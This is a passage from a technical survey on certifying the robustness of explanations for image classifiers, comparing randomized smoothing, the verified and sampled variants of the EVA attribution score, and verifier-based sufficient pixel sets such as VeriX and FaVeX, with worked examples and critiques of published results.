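Discarding some of the noisy copies, such as those whose label has changed, can invalidate the certificate. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows this for classifiers. Suppose a filter discards 90% of the copies and one label wins 90% of the rest. That label has only 9% of all the copies, and the theorem applies to that 9%. The share of copies that survive the filter can change as the image changes, so a percentage of the survivors may change much faster than the formula allows.

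In their one-dimensional example, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the filter keeps only values below −1 or above 1. At the point −0.1, the leading label has 57.6% of the surviving votes. The formula turns this share into a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at 0, only 0.1 away. Khilji and colleagues also found such failures with a published filter for a trained model. Their simplest correction counts the discarded copies in the total. By the same reasoning, a pixel would need more than 75% of all copies to survive the filter and agree on it.

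If every copy is kept, many of them may be misclassified at high noise. The theorem holds whether each map explains the original class or the class predicted for that copy, but always explaining the original class avoids mixing maps for different classes.

Noise also removes detail. A standard deviation of 0.15 is about 38 steps on the 255-step colour scale, and a network trained only on clean images may respond badly to it. If the classifier no longer recognises the noisy images, stable votes don't make the map informative. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of noise on a ResNet-18 that detects smiles in CelebA photographs, without retraining it on noise. The share of correct certified predictions fell from 93% at noise of 0.02 to 72% at 0.10 and 45% at 0.50.

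Their alternative matches the noise to natural variation. For each image, it finds the 500 most similar training images and adds noise only along the directions in which these differ, with more noise where they differ more. Certified accuracy stayed at 92% even at a noise setting of 0.50. But the two methods certify different regions, so the same setting doesn't give the same protection. The new region is an ellipsoid within at most 500 directions. The guarantee doesn't cover perturbations that leave those directions, as an attacker's usually would.

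Niazi and colleagues tested this on classification, segmentation, learned concepts and image-to-text retrieval. The vote for each pixel of an attribution map could use the same noise, since they already certify individual pixels in segmentation. The certificate would then cover changes such as a slightly larger lesion in an X-ray, if the similar images vary in lesion size.

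## One importance score computed both ways

Smoothing certifies explanations that are averages, but other explanations define importance using a maximum over the perturbation ball. *Don't Lie to Me!* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, CVPR 2023) computes one such score in two ways on the same networks. EVA uses verified bounds, and its variant EVAemp uses random perturbations. This compares the two kinds of bound directly, although for computing an explanation map rather than for measuring how far a finished map can change.

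### From adversarial overlap to a map

The score starts from the adversarial overlap, the most by which any other class can exceed the predicted class $c$ inside the ball $B$:

$$AO(x, B) = \max_{\delta \in B,\; c' \neq c}\; \big(f_{c'}(x+\delta) - f_c(x+\delta)\big).$$

Let $B_u$ be the set of images in the ball $B$ that keep the original pixel values in region $u$. The importance of $u$ is the drop in overlap when the region is held fixed, $AO(x,B) - AO(x,B_u)$. The drop is never negative, because every image in $B_u$ is also in $B$.

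In the two-pixel network at radius 0.2, the overlap is −0.1 when both pixels can change. Holding the first pixel at 0.5 lowers the overlap to −0.5. Holding the second at 0.2 does not change the overlap, because the attacker can still reach the worst image, $(0.3, 0.2)$. The exact scores are therefore 0.4 for the first pixel and 0 for the second.

For larger networks the exact overlap is usually out of reach, so EVA replaces it with a verified upper bound:

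$$\overline{AO}(x,B) = \max_{c' \neq c} \overline{f}_{c'}(x,B) - \underline{f}_c(x,B), \qquad \mathrm{EVA}(x,u,B) = \overline{AO}(x,B) - \overline{AO}(x,B_u).$$

Fel and colleagues divided each image into a grid of 12 by 12 cells. One map therefore takes 145 bounds, one for the full ball and one for each cell.

The choice of verifier can change the map. With plain intervals, the bound for the two-pixel network is 0.2 for the full ball and −0.1 with either pixel fixed, so EVA gives both pixels a score of 0.3. With CROWN, the linear relaxation that works backwards from the output, EVA gives the correct scores of 0.4 and 0.

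### The sampled and attacked versions

EVAemp keeps the formula but replaces each verified bound with the largest overlap among $N$ uniform random perturbations:

$$\widehat{AO}(x,B) = \max_{i \le N,\; c' \neq c}\; \big(f_{c'}(x+\delta_i) - f_c(x+\delta_i)\big), \qquad \mathrm{EVAemp}(x,u,B) = \widehat{AO}(x,B) - \widehat{AO}(x,B_u).$$

A third version, Greedy-AO, uses adversarial attacks to find the overlap. It adapts Greedy-AS, a method from *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020). Greedy-AS attacks many random sets of pixels, fits a linear model to the distances at which the attacks succeed, and adds the pixels with the best coefficients to its selection. It then repeats this with the remaining pixels.

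EVAemp is a more controlled comparison with EVA than Greedy-AO is, because EVAemp differs from EVA only in how it estimates the overlap, while Greedy-AO differs in both the attack and the step-by-step selection.

### The four metrics

Fel and colleagues scored every map in four ways:

- **Deletion** replaces pixels with random values, starting with the most important, and measures the area under the curve of the class probability. A good map makes the probability fall quickly, so lower is better.
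- **Insertion** starts from random values and restores the most important pixels first. Higher is better.
- **Fidelity** ($\mu$Fidelity) replaces random sets containing 20% of the pixels and correlates the fall in probability with the total importance of each set. Higher is better.
- **Robustness-$S_r$** measures how small a perturbation can change the class if it may alter only the most important pixels. Lower is better.

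Robustness-$S_r$ comes from Hsieh and colleagues, who wanted a test that needs no replacement value. Replacing pixels with black, for instance, makes bright pixels seem important and can hide the role of a dark dog. For a set $S$ of pixels, they define

$$\epsilon^*_S = \min_\delta \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that the class changes and } \delta_i = 0 \text{ for } i \notin S .$$

They compute this distance for the top $K$ pixels of a map, plot it for increasing $K$ and take the area under the curve. For a companion measure, Robustness-$\overline{S_r}$, they hold the top pixels fixed and attack the others, so a higher value is better. On 100 MNIST images, the area under the Robustness-$S_r$ curve was 82.8 for Greedy-AS, 91.7 for plain gradients, 101.5 for SHAP and 193.8 for a random ranking.

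These distances come from projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, so they are upper bounds on the true minimum distance. A verifier would give lower bounds, but Hsieh and colleagues considered verification too slow and its estimates too loose. For adversarial overlap, an attack instead gives the lower bound and a verifier gives the upper bound.

The metric also favours methods that use the same attack as the metric. Greedy-AS selects pixels using PGD, so its lead on Robustness-$S_r$ may partly reflect which perturbations PGD finds easily, as Fel and colleagues point out.

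The four metrics test whether the map is useful for predicting what happens when pixels change. They don't measure how close a score is to the true drop in overlap, so a poor estimate of the drop can still do well on them.

### Verified bounds against random samples

The MNIST network had five fully connected layers and over 98% accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network had three convolutional layers and 75% accuracy. Fel and colleagues averaged each metric over 500 images and reported these results:

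| Images | Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher) | Fidelity (higher) | Robustness-$S_r$ (lower) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Greedy-AS | 0.260 | 0.497 | 0.110 | 0.061 | 335 s |
| | Greedy-AO | 0.237 | 0.572 | 0.244 | 0.063 | 290 s |
| | EVAemp | 0.101 | 0.621 | 0.378 | 0.067 | 14.4 s |
| | EVA | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.428 | 0.069 | 1.29 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Greedy-AS | 0.205 | 0.264 | −0.003 | 0.013 | 4,618 s |
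| | Greedy-AO | 0.162 | 0.283 | 0.041 | 0.024 | 2,874 s |
| | EVAemp | 0.184 | 0.270 | 0.397 | 0.022 | 186.6 s |
| | EVA | 0.164 | 0.290 | 0.352 | 0.025 | 12.7 s |

EVA scored better than EVAemp on deletion and insertion for both datasets, and on fidelity for MNIST. EVAemp had better fidelity on CIFAR-10 and better robustness scores on both datasets. Some of these differences are tiny, such as 0.067 against 0.069, and without error bars we can't tell whether they would hold for a different choice of images.

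The clearest advantage of verification is speed. EVA was 11 times faster than EVAemp on MNIST and 15 times faster on CIFAR-10. Computing one verified bound for a whole ball takes as much computation as a few classifications, while finding each sampled maximum requires many classifications.

The absolute times are uncertain because the main results table lists 1.29 and 12.7 seconds for 500 maps, while the appendix and the first version, which Fel and colleagues posted in 2022, list the same times for 100 maps. One EVA map for MNIST therefore took either 2.6 or 12.9 milliseconds on an Nvidia P100 processor. The ratios are the same either way, provided both methods produced the same number of maps.

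The paper does not state $N$, the number of random perturbations, but the running times allow a rough estimate. RISE classified 6,000 masked images per map and took 2.26 seconds on MNIST and 20.5 seconds on CIFAR-10. If EVAemp classified images at the same speed, it made about 38,000 classifications per map on MNIST and 55,000 on CIFAR-10. Each map used 145 balls, so each ball got roughly 260 perturbations on MNIST and 380 on CIFAR-10. For a linear score with equal weights, that many random perturbations would find only about 6% of the largest change on MNIST and 3% on CIFAR-10.

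Random noise also affects the differences between cells. For the same linear score, with 144 equal cells and 260 draws per ball, fixing one cell lowers the expected sampled maximum by about 0.01 standard deviations of the score, while the maximum varies by about 0.4 standard deviations from one set of draws to the next. Reusing the same draws for every cell, with that cell's changes set to zero, would cut the variation to roughly 0.08. The paper doesn't say whether EVAemp reuses draws. EVAemp's good results suggest that importance in these networks is concentrated in far fewer cells than in the linear example.

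### Tighter bounds and better maps

Fel and colleagues tried different verifiers on MNIST and concluded that tighter bounds produce better explanations. In the table below, "forward" is a method that carries linear functions of the pixels from input to output, "backward" is CROWN, and "tightness" is the average upper bound on the overlap.

| Verifier | Tightness (lower is tighter) | Deletion | Insertion | Fidelity | Robustness-$S_r$ |
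|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4.58 | 0.148 | 0.588 | 0.222 | 0.077 |
| Forward | 2.66 | 0.150 | 0.580 | 0.209 | 0.078 |
| Backward | 2.36 | 0.115 | 0.607 | 0.274 | 0.074 |
| All three combined | 1.55 | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.428 | 0.069 |

The combination has the tightest bounds and the best maps, but tighter bounds don't always produce better maps. In the first two rows, the forward method's bounds are much tighter than those from plain intervals, yet its maps are slightly worse on all four metrics.

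The formula for EVA explains how this can happen. Suppose the verified bound exceeds the true overlap by $g$ in the full ball and by $g_u$ when region $u$ is fixed. Then

$$\mathrm{EVA}(x,u,B) = \text{true drop} + (g - g_u).$$

If a verifier overestimates every overlap by the same amount, however large, the errors cancel. The full-ball bound doesn't affect the metrics because it adds the same constant to every cell, which leaves the ranking and the correlation in the fidelity score unchanged. Variation in $g_u$ from cell to cell does affect them, and average tightness does not measure that variation. In the two-pixel network, intervals overestimate the overlap by 0.4 with the first pixel fixed and by 0 with the second fixed, which is exactly enough to hide the difference between the two pixels.

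The two tables together also weaken the case for verification. On MNIST, EVAemp beat EVA on all four metrics whenever EVA used only one of intervals, the forward method or CROWN. EVA led only when it combined all three. On CIFAR-10, EVA used the forward method, either alone or with intervals (the paper gives both descriptions), so weak bounds may explain EVAemp's better fidelity there.

The tightness figures are hard to reconcile with the stated radius of 0.5. For a ReLU network with the MNIST network's layer sizes and a standard random initialization, interval bounds at that radius would give an overlap of around 16,000. The table may use a smaller radius or a logarithmic scale.

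A radius of 0.5 is also too large for the bounds to prove much about predictions. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by at most 0.5 can turn any image into uniform mid-grey. The classifier assigns that grey image to one class, so no verifier could certify a prediction of any of the other nine. EVA still ranks the cells, but a good ranking does not imply that any prediction is robust.

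### The ImageNet hybrid

For the large network VGG-16, Fel and colleagues combined sampling with verification. They split the network into a first part $h$, which ends at the penultimate layer with its 4,096 units, and a second part that computes the class scores. The calculation has three steps:

1. Draw random perturbations and record the smallest and largest value of each of the 4,096 units.
2. Treat these sampled ranges as if they were verified, and propagate them through the rest of the network to get a bound on the overlap.
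3. Repeat with region $u$ fixed and subtract.

The result in the 2022 version is $F(h(x), P) - F(h(x), P_u)$, where $P$ and $P_u$ are the boxes of sampled ranges and $F$ is the verified bound over a box. With this split, the verified part is one layer out of 16.

The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the overlap. Random draws miss the extremes, so the sampled ranges are too narrow, which makes the overlap too small. But the box also allows combinations of unit values that no image produces, which makes it too large.

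The two-pixel network shows both effects when its two ReLUs serve as the penultimate layer. With the draws $(0.35, 0.05)$ and $(0.5, 0.35)$, the first ReLU outputs 0.4 and 0.85, and the second outputs 0.3 and 0.15. The lowest outputs of the two ReLUs add up to 0.55, so the hybrid gives an overlap of −0.05, above the true value of −0.1. With the draws $(0.5, 0.3)$ and $(0.45, 0.2)$, the lowest outputs are 0.65 and 0.2, and the hybrid gives −0.35, far below the true value. The hybrid's overlap is guaranteed only to be at least as large as the maximum that plain sampling finds from the same draws, because the box contains every sampled point.

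Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the hybrid gives up the theoretical guarantee. But they write in the caption of their main table that only EVA guarantees an exhaustive search of the perturbations, and they don't exclude the ImageNet results.

Those results don't show whether verification helped, because the appendix gives a single set of ImageNet figures for EVA and EVAemp, identical to the hybrid's figures in the main table. The scores are 0.070 for deletion, 0.289 for insertion, 0.048 for fidelity and 0.758 for robustness. The insertion score was the best of the 11 methods in that table. EVA came third on fidelity, behind RISE at 0.154 and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, at 0.054, although the text ranks it second.

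The hybrid also loses the speed advantage because it has to sample. It took 65 seconds per map, compared with 12 seconds for RISE and half an hour for Greedy-AS.

### A valid range for the drop

EVA subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result is not an upper bound on the true drop, and EVAemp is not a lower bound because it subtracts one lower bound from another. Bounding the drop requires an upper bound for one term of the subtraction and a lower bound for the other.

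Let $L$ and $U$ be a lower and an upper bound on the overlap in the full ball, and $L_u$ and $U_u$ the same with region $u$ fixed. The drop is largest if the first overlap is as high as possible and the second as low as possible, and smallest in the opposite case. Since it cannot be negative,

$$\max(0,\; L - U_u) \;\le\; AO(x,B) - AO(x,B_u) \;\le\; U - L_u .$$

As an invented example, suppose sampling gives an overlap of 0.6 in the full ball and 0.4 with the region fixed, while the verified bounds are 1.5 and 1.1. EVA is then $1.5 - 1.1 = 0.4$, and EVAemp is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. The lower limit on the true drop is $0.6 - 1.1 = -0.5$, which is raised to 0, and the upper limit is $1.5 - 0.4 = 1.1$. The drop would be 0 if both overlaps were 1.0, and 1.1 if they were 1.5 and 0.4.

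The rough agreement between EVA and EVAemp here is therefore no evidence that either is accurate. The region may not matter at all, or it may matter almost three times as much as EVA indicates.

Proving that one region is more important than another can be easier than measuring the importance of either. The full-ball overlap is the same for both, so region $u$ is more important than region $v$ if fixing $u$ leaves less overlap than fixing $v$. To prove this, it is enough to show that $U_u < L_v$, where $U_u$ is the upper bound on the overlap with $u$ fixed and $L_v$ is the lower bound with $v$ fixed.

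Suppose a second region has bounds of 1.2 and 1.4 when fixed. The perturbation that achieved 1.2 is also in the full ball, so $L$ rises from 0.6 to 1.2. The first region's drop now lies between 0.1 and 1.1, and the second's between 0 and 0.3. These ranges overlap only because both include the uncertainty about the full ball. The first region is certainly more important, because its upper bound when fixed, 1.1, is less than the second region's lower bound, 1.2.

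Better searches and tighter verifiers both narrow the range. Random sampling gives poor lower bounds for images, so a gradient-based attack on each ball is the natural replacement. The attacks would make EVA slower, since a map with 144 cells needs 145 of them as well as 145 verified bounds.

Fel and colleagues also use EVA to explain why the network did not choose another class, for example why it classified a digit as 4 and not 9. They consider only that other class in the overlap and compute two scores per cell, one for perturbations that raise pixel values and one for those that lower them. The final score is the first minus the second, so it combines four upper bounds, two added and two subtracted. A valid range for the final score would also need a lower bound for each of the four.

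### Theorems about the exact score

Fel and colleagues prove that EVA is optimal for Robustness-$S_r$ when the smallest perturbation that changes the class, $\delta^*$, is unique and the ball's radius equals its size. Every pixel that $\delta^*$ changes then receives a positive score, because fixing that pixel rules out the only successful attack in the ball. Every other pixel receives zero, because fixing it leaves $\delta^*$ available. If $\delta^*$ changes $m$ pixels, these are the top $m$ in the map, and no other set of $m$ pixels permits a smaller successful attack. The same holds for every larger set that the ranking selects.

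The proof holds for the exact overlap but not for the verified bound that EVA computes. A verifier can give a positive score to a pixel that isn't involved in the attack, as intervals did with the second pixel of the two-pixel network. The experiments also used a fixed radius instead of the distance to the nearest successful attack.

The theorem has little bearing on the $\ell_\infty$ balls in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments. For a linear score, the closest $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that changes the class changes every pixel with a non-zero weight by the full radius. If all the weights are non-zero, $m$ is the total number of pixels, and the theorem only guarantees that the set of all pixels is optimal. If some weight is zero, that pixel can change by any amount up to the radius, so the closest perturbation is not unique and the theorem doesn't apply. An $\ell_1$ ball, which limits the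 sum of all changes, would suit the theorem better because the closest perturbation often changes few pixels.

The exact score can also be zero for two pixels that matter together, a weakness that the uniqueness condition hides. Suppose the overlap is $\max(\delta_1, \delta_2) - 0.1$ and each $\delta$ can reach 0.2. The maximum overlap in the full ball is then 0.1. Fixing either pixel leaves it at 0.1 because the attacker can use the other one, so both pixels score zero. Fixing both lowers the overlap to −0.1 and protects the prediction. Scoring pairs of regions would solve this problem, but perfect bounds would not.

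A second theorem by Fel and colleagues bounds how much EVA's own scores can change when the image changes. If each class score changes by at most $L_f$ times the $\ell_2$ distance between two images, then moving the image by a distance $r$ changes a region's EVA score by at most $4L_f(\epsilon + r)$. When the image is unchanged ($r = 0$), the bound is still $4L_f\epsilon$ rather than zero.

A sharper limit does not depend on $\epsilon$. Moving the image by $r$ changes the difference between two class scores by at most $2L_f r$ for every fixed perturbation, so the maximum over all perturbations also changes by at most $2L_f r$. EVA's score is the difference between two such maxima, so it changes by at most $4L_f r$. For a whole map of 144 cells, the limit on the $\ell_2$ change is $\sqrt{144} = 12$ times larger, or $48L_f r$.

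This argument also requires the exact importance score, and verification can do worse than sampling without it. CROWN's lower line for an undecided ReLU switches between two positions depending on the unit's range, so its bound can jump. Consider a predicted class with score $\mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$, a rival class with a constant score, and a radius of 0.2. If $x_1$ is slightly above $x_2$, CROWN's lower bound on the predicted class's score is about −0.4 for the full ball and −0.2 with $x_1$ fixed, so EVA gives the first pixel an importance score of 0.2. If $x_1$ is slightly below $x_2$, both bounds are 0, so the importance score is 0, which is the exact value in both cases.

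EVAemp satisfies the sharper limit if it uses the same random perturbations for both images, because the argument holds for a maximum over any fixed list of perturbations. It does not if it draws new perturbations for each image, since the sampled maxima then vary by chance.

### Work since 2023

*Sparks of Explainability*, Fel's doctoral thesis, repeats the published comparison of EVA and EVAemp without a new test. It also reports user studies in which attribution maps helped people identify biases in simple cases but were of little use for understanding models in complex ones. A better deletion or insertion score is therefore weak evidence that a map will help people.

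Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, including Ducoffe, take a stricter approach in a more recent paper, *FAME* (2026). They write that hybrid methods such as EVA "often fail to preserve the mathematical properties of the explanation". They look for sets of pixels that provably preserve the prediction, and compare their method with VeriX+, another formal method, but not with EVA.

Two of their techniques would nevertheless improve EVA. They use CROWN to bound the difference between two class scores directly, which is tighter than bounding each class separately, as EVA's formula does. The direct bound is also the sum of a constant and a separate contribution from each pixel. One backward pass gives all the contributions, and leaving out those of a fixed region gives a valid upper bound on the remaining overlap. One calculation could therefore replace EVA's 145, although recomputing the bound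 for each region can make it tighter.

In the newer experiments, Boumazouza and colleagues also use much smaller balls, with a radius of 0.05 on MNIST and 0.01 on traffic signs, compared with 0.5 in EVA's tests. They warn that when a relaxation is too loose, the method cannot remove any pixels from the explanation. EVA ranks every cell however loose the bounds are, so its output does not show when they are too loose.

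## Testing whether the highlighted pixels fix the prediction

An explanation can be a set of pixels instead of a map of scores. Such a set is sufficient if holding its pixels fixed guarantees the prediction, however the other pixels change within the ball. For an image $x$, a ball $B$ and a set of pixels $A$, the condition is

$$\text{class}(x') = \text{class}(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in B \text{ with } x'_A = x_A .$$

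A verifier can check this directly, because it is an ordinary robustness question in which only the pixels outside $A$ may change. We can test any attribution map the same way by taking $A$ to be its highest-scoring pixels. The gradient map of the two-pixel network passes this test at radius 0.3, because fixing the first pixel guarantees the prediction.

Fixing every pixel always preserves the prediction, so a sufficient set is useful only if it is also small. The radius must also be large enough for the prediction to change somewhere in the ball. Otherwise, as in the two-pixel network at radius 0.2, the empty set is sufficient and doesn't show which pixels matter.

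### One verifier query per pixel

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, find a small sufficient set by testing pixels one at a time. Their procedure, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, starts with every pixel fixed:

1. Take the next pixel in a chosen order.
2. Ask the verifier whether the prediction holds when this pixel and all the pixels freed so far can change by up to $\epsilon$.
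3. If it does, free the pixel for good. If the verifier finds a counterexample, keep the pixel fixed and save the counterexample.
4. After the last pixel, return the fixed pixels as the explanation.

An MNIST digit takes 784 queries, one per pixel. No pixel needs a second query because the set of free pixels never shrinks. A counterexample remains valid when more pixels are freed, so a pixel that fails once would fail again later. If the verifier is sound, the final set is sufficient. If it is also complete, removing any pixel from the set would make it insufficient.

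The pixels that fix the prediction can include some that a person would ignore. For a handwritten "2", Wu and colleagues obtained a set with many background pixels as well as parts of the stroke. They suggest that some dark pixels must stay dark for the prediction to hold, since filling them in could turn the digit into a "0" or a "3".

A sufficient set from which no pixel can be removed isn't necessarily the smallest one. Suppose the margin is 1.0 and three pixels can lower it by up to 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, with their effects adding up. If the procedure starts by freeing the first pixel, it can't free either of the others, so the explanation consists of those two. If it starts with the second and third, it can free both, and the explanation is the first pixel alone.

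The order also matters on real networks. De Palma and colleagues computed explanations for 100 traffic-sign images on a network with 100 ReLUs. The average explanation had 852 features with VeriX's order, but 287 when they first tested the features that individually lowered the verified margin least.

Finding the smallest set of features that fixes the prediction is much harder than finding a set that stops fixing it if any feature is removed. For general neural networks, finding the smallest set can require exponentially many verifier queries, each of which is NP-hard. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, show that the number of queries grows only linearly with the number of features when the network's score is a sum of functions of one feature each. But they prove that the problem is as hard as in the general case if the functions can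 depend on even a small, fixed number of features.

Refaeli and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty with a stricter condition, which lets a free feature take a different value in each function of the sum. Suppose two functions share a free feature, and their values are −2 and 3 when it is 0, and 3 and −2 when it is 1. The true total is always 1. Under the stricter condition, the total can be −4, because the feature can be 0 in the first function and 1 in the second. Interval bounds are loose for the same reason. Any set that meets the stricter condition is still sufficient, and across nine benchmarks they found much smaller sets than the deletion procedure did. Their method needs networks built as such sums, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary image classifier.

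### When the verifier runs out of time

On larger networks, many queries time out. The deletion procedure keeps a pixel fixed after a timeout, which preserves the guarantee but makes the explanation larger. The explanation then contains pixels that may be irrelevant and does not distinguish them from pixels that have a counterexample.

FaVeX, the system by De Palma and colleagues, reports three groups instead: pixels proved irrelevant, pixels with a counterexample, and undecided pixels. It also lets the undecided pixels keep changing in later queries. They illustrate the difference with a small network trained on medical records with nine features, at a radius of 0.6. (The paper prints only eight input values, but its code includes a script for the example.)

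| Feature | Undecided features stay fixed | Undecided features can change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Proved irrelevant | Proved irrelevant |
| 6 | Counterexample | Counterexample |
| 7 | Timeout | Timeout |
| 8 | Proved irrelevant | Counterexample |
| 9 | Timeout | Counterexample |

The first method returns features 6, 7 and 9, and the second returns 6, 7, 8 and 9. Both sets are sufficient. The second set is larger, but it has counterexamples for three of its four features, compared with one of three in the first set.

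The second run's counterexample for feature 8 may not depend on feature 8. It must change feature 7, because the first run proved that changing features 1 to 5 and 8 together cannot alter the prediction while feature 7 is fixed. But the verifier never ruled out a counterexample that changes only features 1 to 5 and 7. A quick check is to restore feature 8 to its original value in the counterexample and classify the result. If the label is still wrong, feature 7 has a counterexample and feature 8 may be irrelevant.

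The example also violates the paper's definition, which requires the verifier to be unable to prove any further feature irrelevant alongside those already proved. The first run showed that the verifier could do this for feature 8. A final pass that retests each remaining feature with only the proved ones free would catch such cases.

### Explanation sizes and running times

De Palma and colleagues tested both methods on two convolutional networks, trained so that their predictions would be easier to verify. The smaller has about 25,000 ReLUs and the larger 230,000, with 17 million parameters. Each query had a limit of 60 seconds. The averages below cover 10 images for the smaller network and 3 for the larger:

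| Network and images | Radius | Undecided pixels | Explanation size | With a counterexample | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 ReLUs, MNIST | 0.25 | Fixed | 248 | 0 | 45 min |
| | | Free | 255 | 160 | 10 min |
| 25,000 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Fixed | 461 | 0 | 2.5 h |
| | | Free | 462 | 210 | 19 min |
| 230,000 ReLUs, MNIST | 0.25 | Fixed | 452 | 0 | 4.0 h |
| | | Free | 457 | 207 | 74 min |
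| 230,000 ReLUs, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | Fixed | 731 | 0 | 7.1 h |
| | | Free | 733 | 467 | 1.8 h |

With undecided pixels fixed, the verifier found no counterexamples. This is likely because each query adds one pixel to a group already proved safe, and one more pixel can make the proof fail even when it isn't enough to change the label. Leaving undecided pixels free enlarges the region until a search can find a real change of label.

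The size of an explanation therefore depends on the verifier as well as the classifier. On the larger MNIST network, the explanation covers 457 pixels, or 58% of the image, but only 45% of those pixels have a counterexample. A stronger verifier might remove many of the rest from the explanation, so we can't conclude from its size that the network relies on more than half the image.

The sets are smaller on very small networks. For a network with 20 ReLUs and a radius of 0.1 on MNIST, explanations averaged 71 pixels, or 9% of the image. Testing pixels one at a time took 183 seconds, while a binary search, which tests large groups first and halves any group that fails, took 65.

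FaVeX took 21 seconds. It begins with the binary search and switches to single pixels after the first one fails, since large irrelevant groups are rare from then on. It also starts each search for a counterexample from the most promising image of the previous search, changing only the newly added pixels. On networks with 100 ReLUs, reusing the splits from earlier branch-and-bound runs sometimes saved more time.

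These gains shrink on large networks. With 230,000 ReLUs, FaVeX was 44% faster than testing one pixel at a time on MNIST and 5% faster on CIFAR-10. De Palma and colleagues note that these networks are small compared with those in many real applications, and that their experiments cover only feedforward ReLU networks.

### Hiding the other pixels

For the sets above, the other pixels stay visible and can change slightly. A different test hides everything outside the explanation, then restores some of it. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using a photograph of a loggerhead sea turtle. A vision transformer still classified the photograph correctly when only the patches selected by LIME were visible. Revealing three more patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

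An explanation has hard stability at radius $r$ if restoring any set of up to $r$ hidden patches leaves the prediction unchanged. The radius is a number of patches, not the size of a change in pixel values. Jin and colleagues divide each photograph into 196 patches and show the top 25%, which leaves 147 hidden. There are 529,544 ways to restore up to three of them and about $10^{15}$ ways to restore up to ten, so checking every case quickly becomes impractical.

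Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, avoid checking each case by smoothing the classifier. Where Gaussian smoothing adds noise to every pixel, their method averages the classifier's output over copies in which each visible patch survives with probability $\lambda$. Restoring a patch affects only the copies that keep it. If class probabilities lie between 0 and 1, each average can therefore change by at most $\lambda$ per restored patch. The prediction is safe for up to

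$$r = \frac{\tilde f_1 - \tilde f_2}{2\lambda}$$

restored patches, where $\tilde f_1$ and $\tilde f_2$ are the two highest smoothed probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 with $\lambda = 0.25$ give 1.6, which certifies one patch.

Averaging over all possible masks would take $2^{196}$ copies. Xue and colleagues instead use a pattern of masks that needs far fewer copies and gives the average exactly, so their certificate has no failure probability.

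The difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the radius is at most $1/(2\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.25$, which Xue and colleagues used in many experiments, the limit is two patches, and the classifier receives on average only 12 of the 49 patches in the explanation. Certifying ten restored patches would require a $\lambda$ of 0.05 or less, which would leave two or three patches visible in a typical copy.

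This heavy masking lowers accuracy. Jin and colleagues plot the drop in accuracy for several networks but do not give numbers. Accuracy falls as $\lambda$ falls, more gradually for transformers than for ResNets, probably because transformers' training already includes random masking.

### Estimating how often the prediction survives

Jin and colleagues propose soft stability, which asks what share of the possible additions keeps the prediction. They restore random sets of up to $r$ patches and count how often the label stays the same. For the estimated share to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of samples must be

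$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} .$$

With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, this gives 150 samples, whatever the network, the number of patches or $r$. But the sample count grows quickly as the error shrinks, and an error of 0.01 would take about 15,000.

They also offer a version for hard stability, which uses the same sample-size formula as random perturbations of an image and has the same weakness. If all 150 samples keep the label, we can be 90% confident only that no more than 1.5% of the additions would change it. For three restored patches, that could still be about 8,000 of the 529,544 possibilities, so the result does not establish hard stability as defined.

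The two guarantees differ in almost every respect:

| | Xue and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Smoothed | Original |
| What holds | Every addition of up to $r$ patches keeps the label | The share of additions that keep the label, to within 0.1 |
| Confidence | Certain | 90% per estimate |
| Largest radius | $1/(2\lambda)$ | All hidden patches |
| Accuracy lost | More as $\lambda$ falls | None |

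Jin and colleagues conclude that their sampled certificates are stronger because they remain informative at much larger radii. But their graphs measure the two methods differently. The masking results show the share of explanations for which every addition is safe, while the sampling results show the share of additions that are safe. An explanation for which 95% of additions are safe does well on the second measure but doesn't count as safe on the first.

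On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, soft stability separated the explanation methods more clearly than the masking certificates did. LIME and SHAP had the highest shares, followed by the gradient-based methods, and all did better than randomly chosen patches. Jin and colleagues list as a limitation that the ranking may depend on patch size and on showing exactly 25% of the patches.

The sampling rule also makes large radii misleading. It gives every set of up to $r$ patches the same chance, and large sets far outnumber small ones. At $r = 3$, about 98% of the samples restore exactly three patches. At $r = 100$, a typical sample restores 73 or 74, because there are more ways to choose about half of the 147 patches than any other number. The estimate then measures the effect of restoring about half of the hidden patches and is almost unaffected by what happens when one or two are restored. Jin and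 colleagues mention an alternative that would fix this by measuring each number of patches separately and reporting the lowest share.

Neither form of stability requires the masked photograph to have the same label as the original. If the explanation for a photograph of a turtle highlights only coral, and the classifier outputs "coral reef" however many patches are revealed, the explanation counts as stable. A tester should therefore first check that the classifier outputs the original label when given only the highlighted patches.

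Although their method works without smoothing, Jin and colleagues found that mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, often improved stability with little loss of accuracy. They support this with a theorem showing that if the share of additions that change the prediction is at most $Q/\gamma$, smoothing lowers this limit to $\lambda Q/\gamma$. Here $\gamma$ is the distance of the score from the point where the label changes, and $Q$ measures how much the restored patches can move the score.

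The published formula for $Q$ omits interactions between restored patches and those already visible. If the score rises only when both are present, the formula predicts no change. Including these interactions makes $Q$ larger but keeps the factor $\lambda$. The theorem also holds $\gamma$ constant, but smoothing can bring a score closer to the point where the label changes. The observed improvement is therefore better evidence than the theorem.

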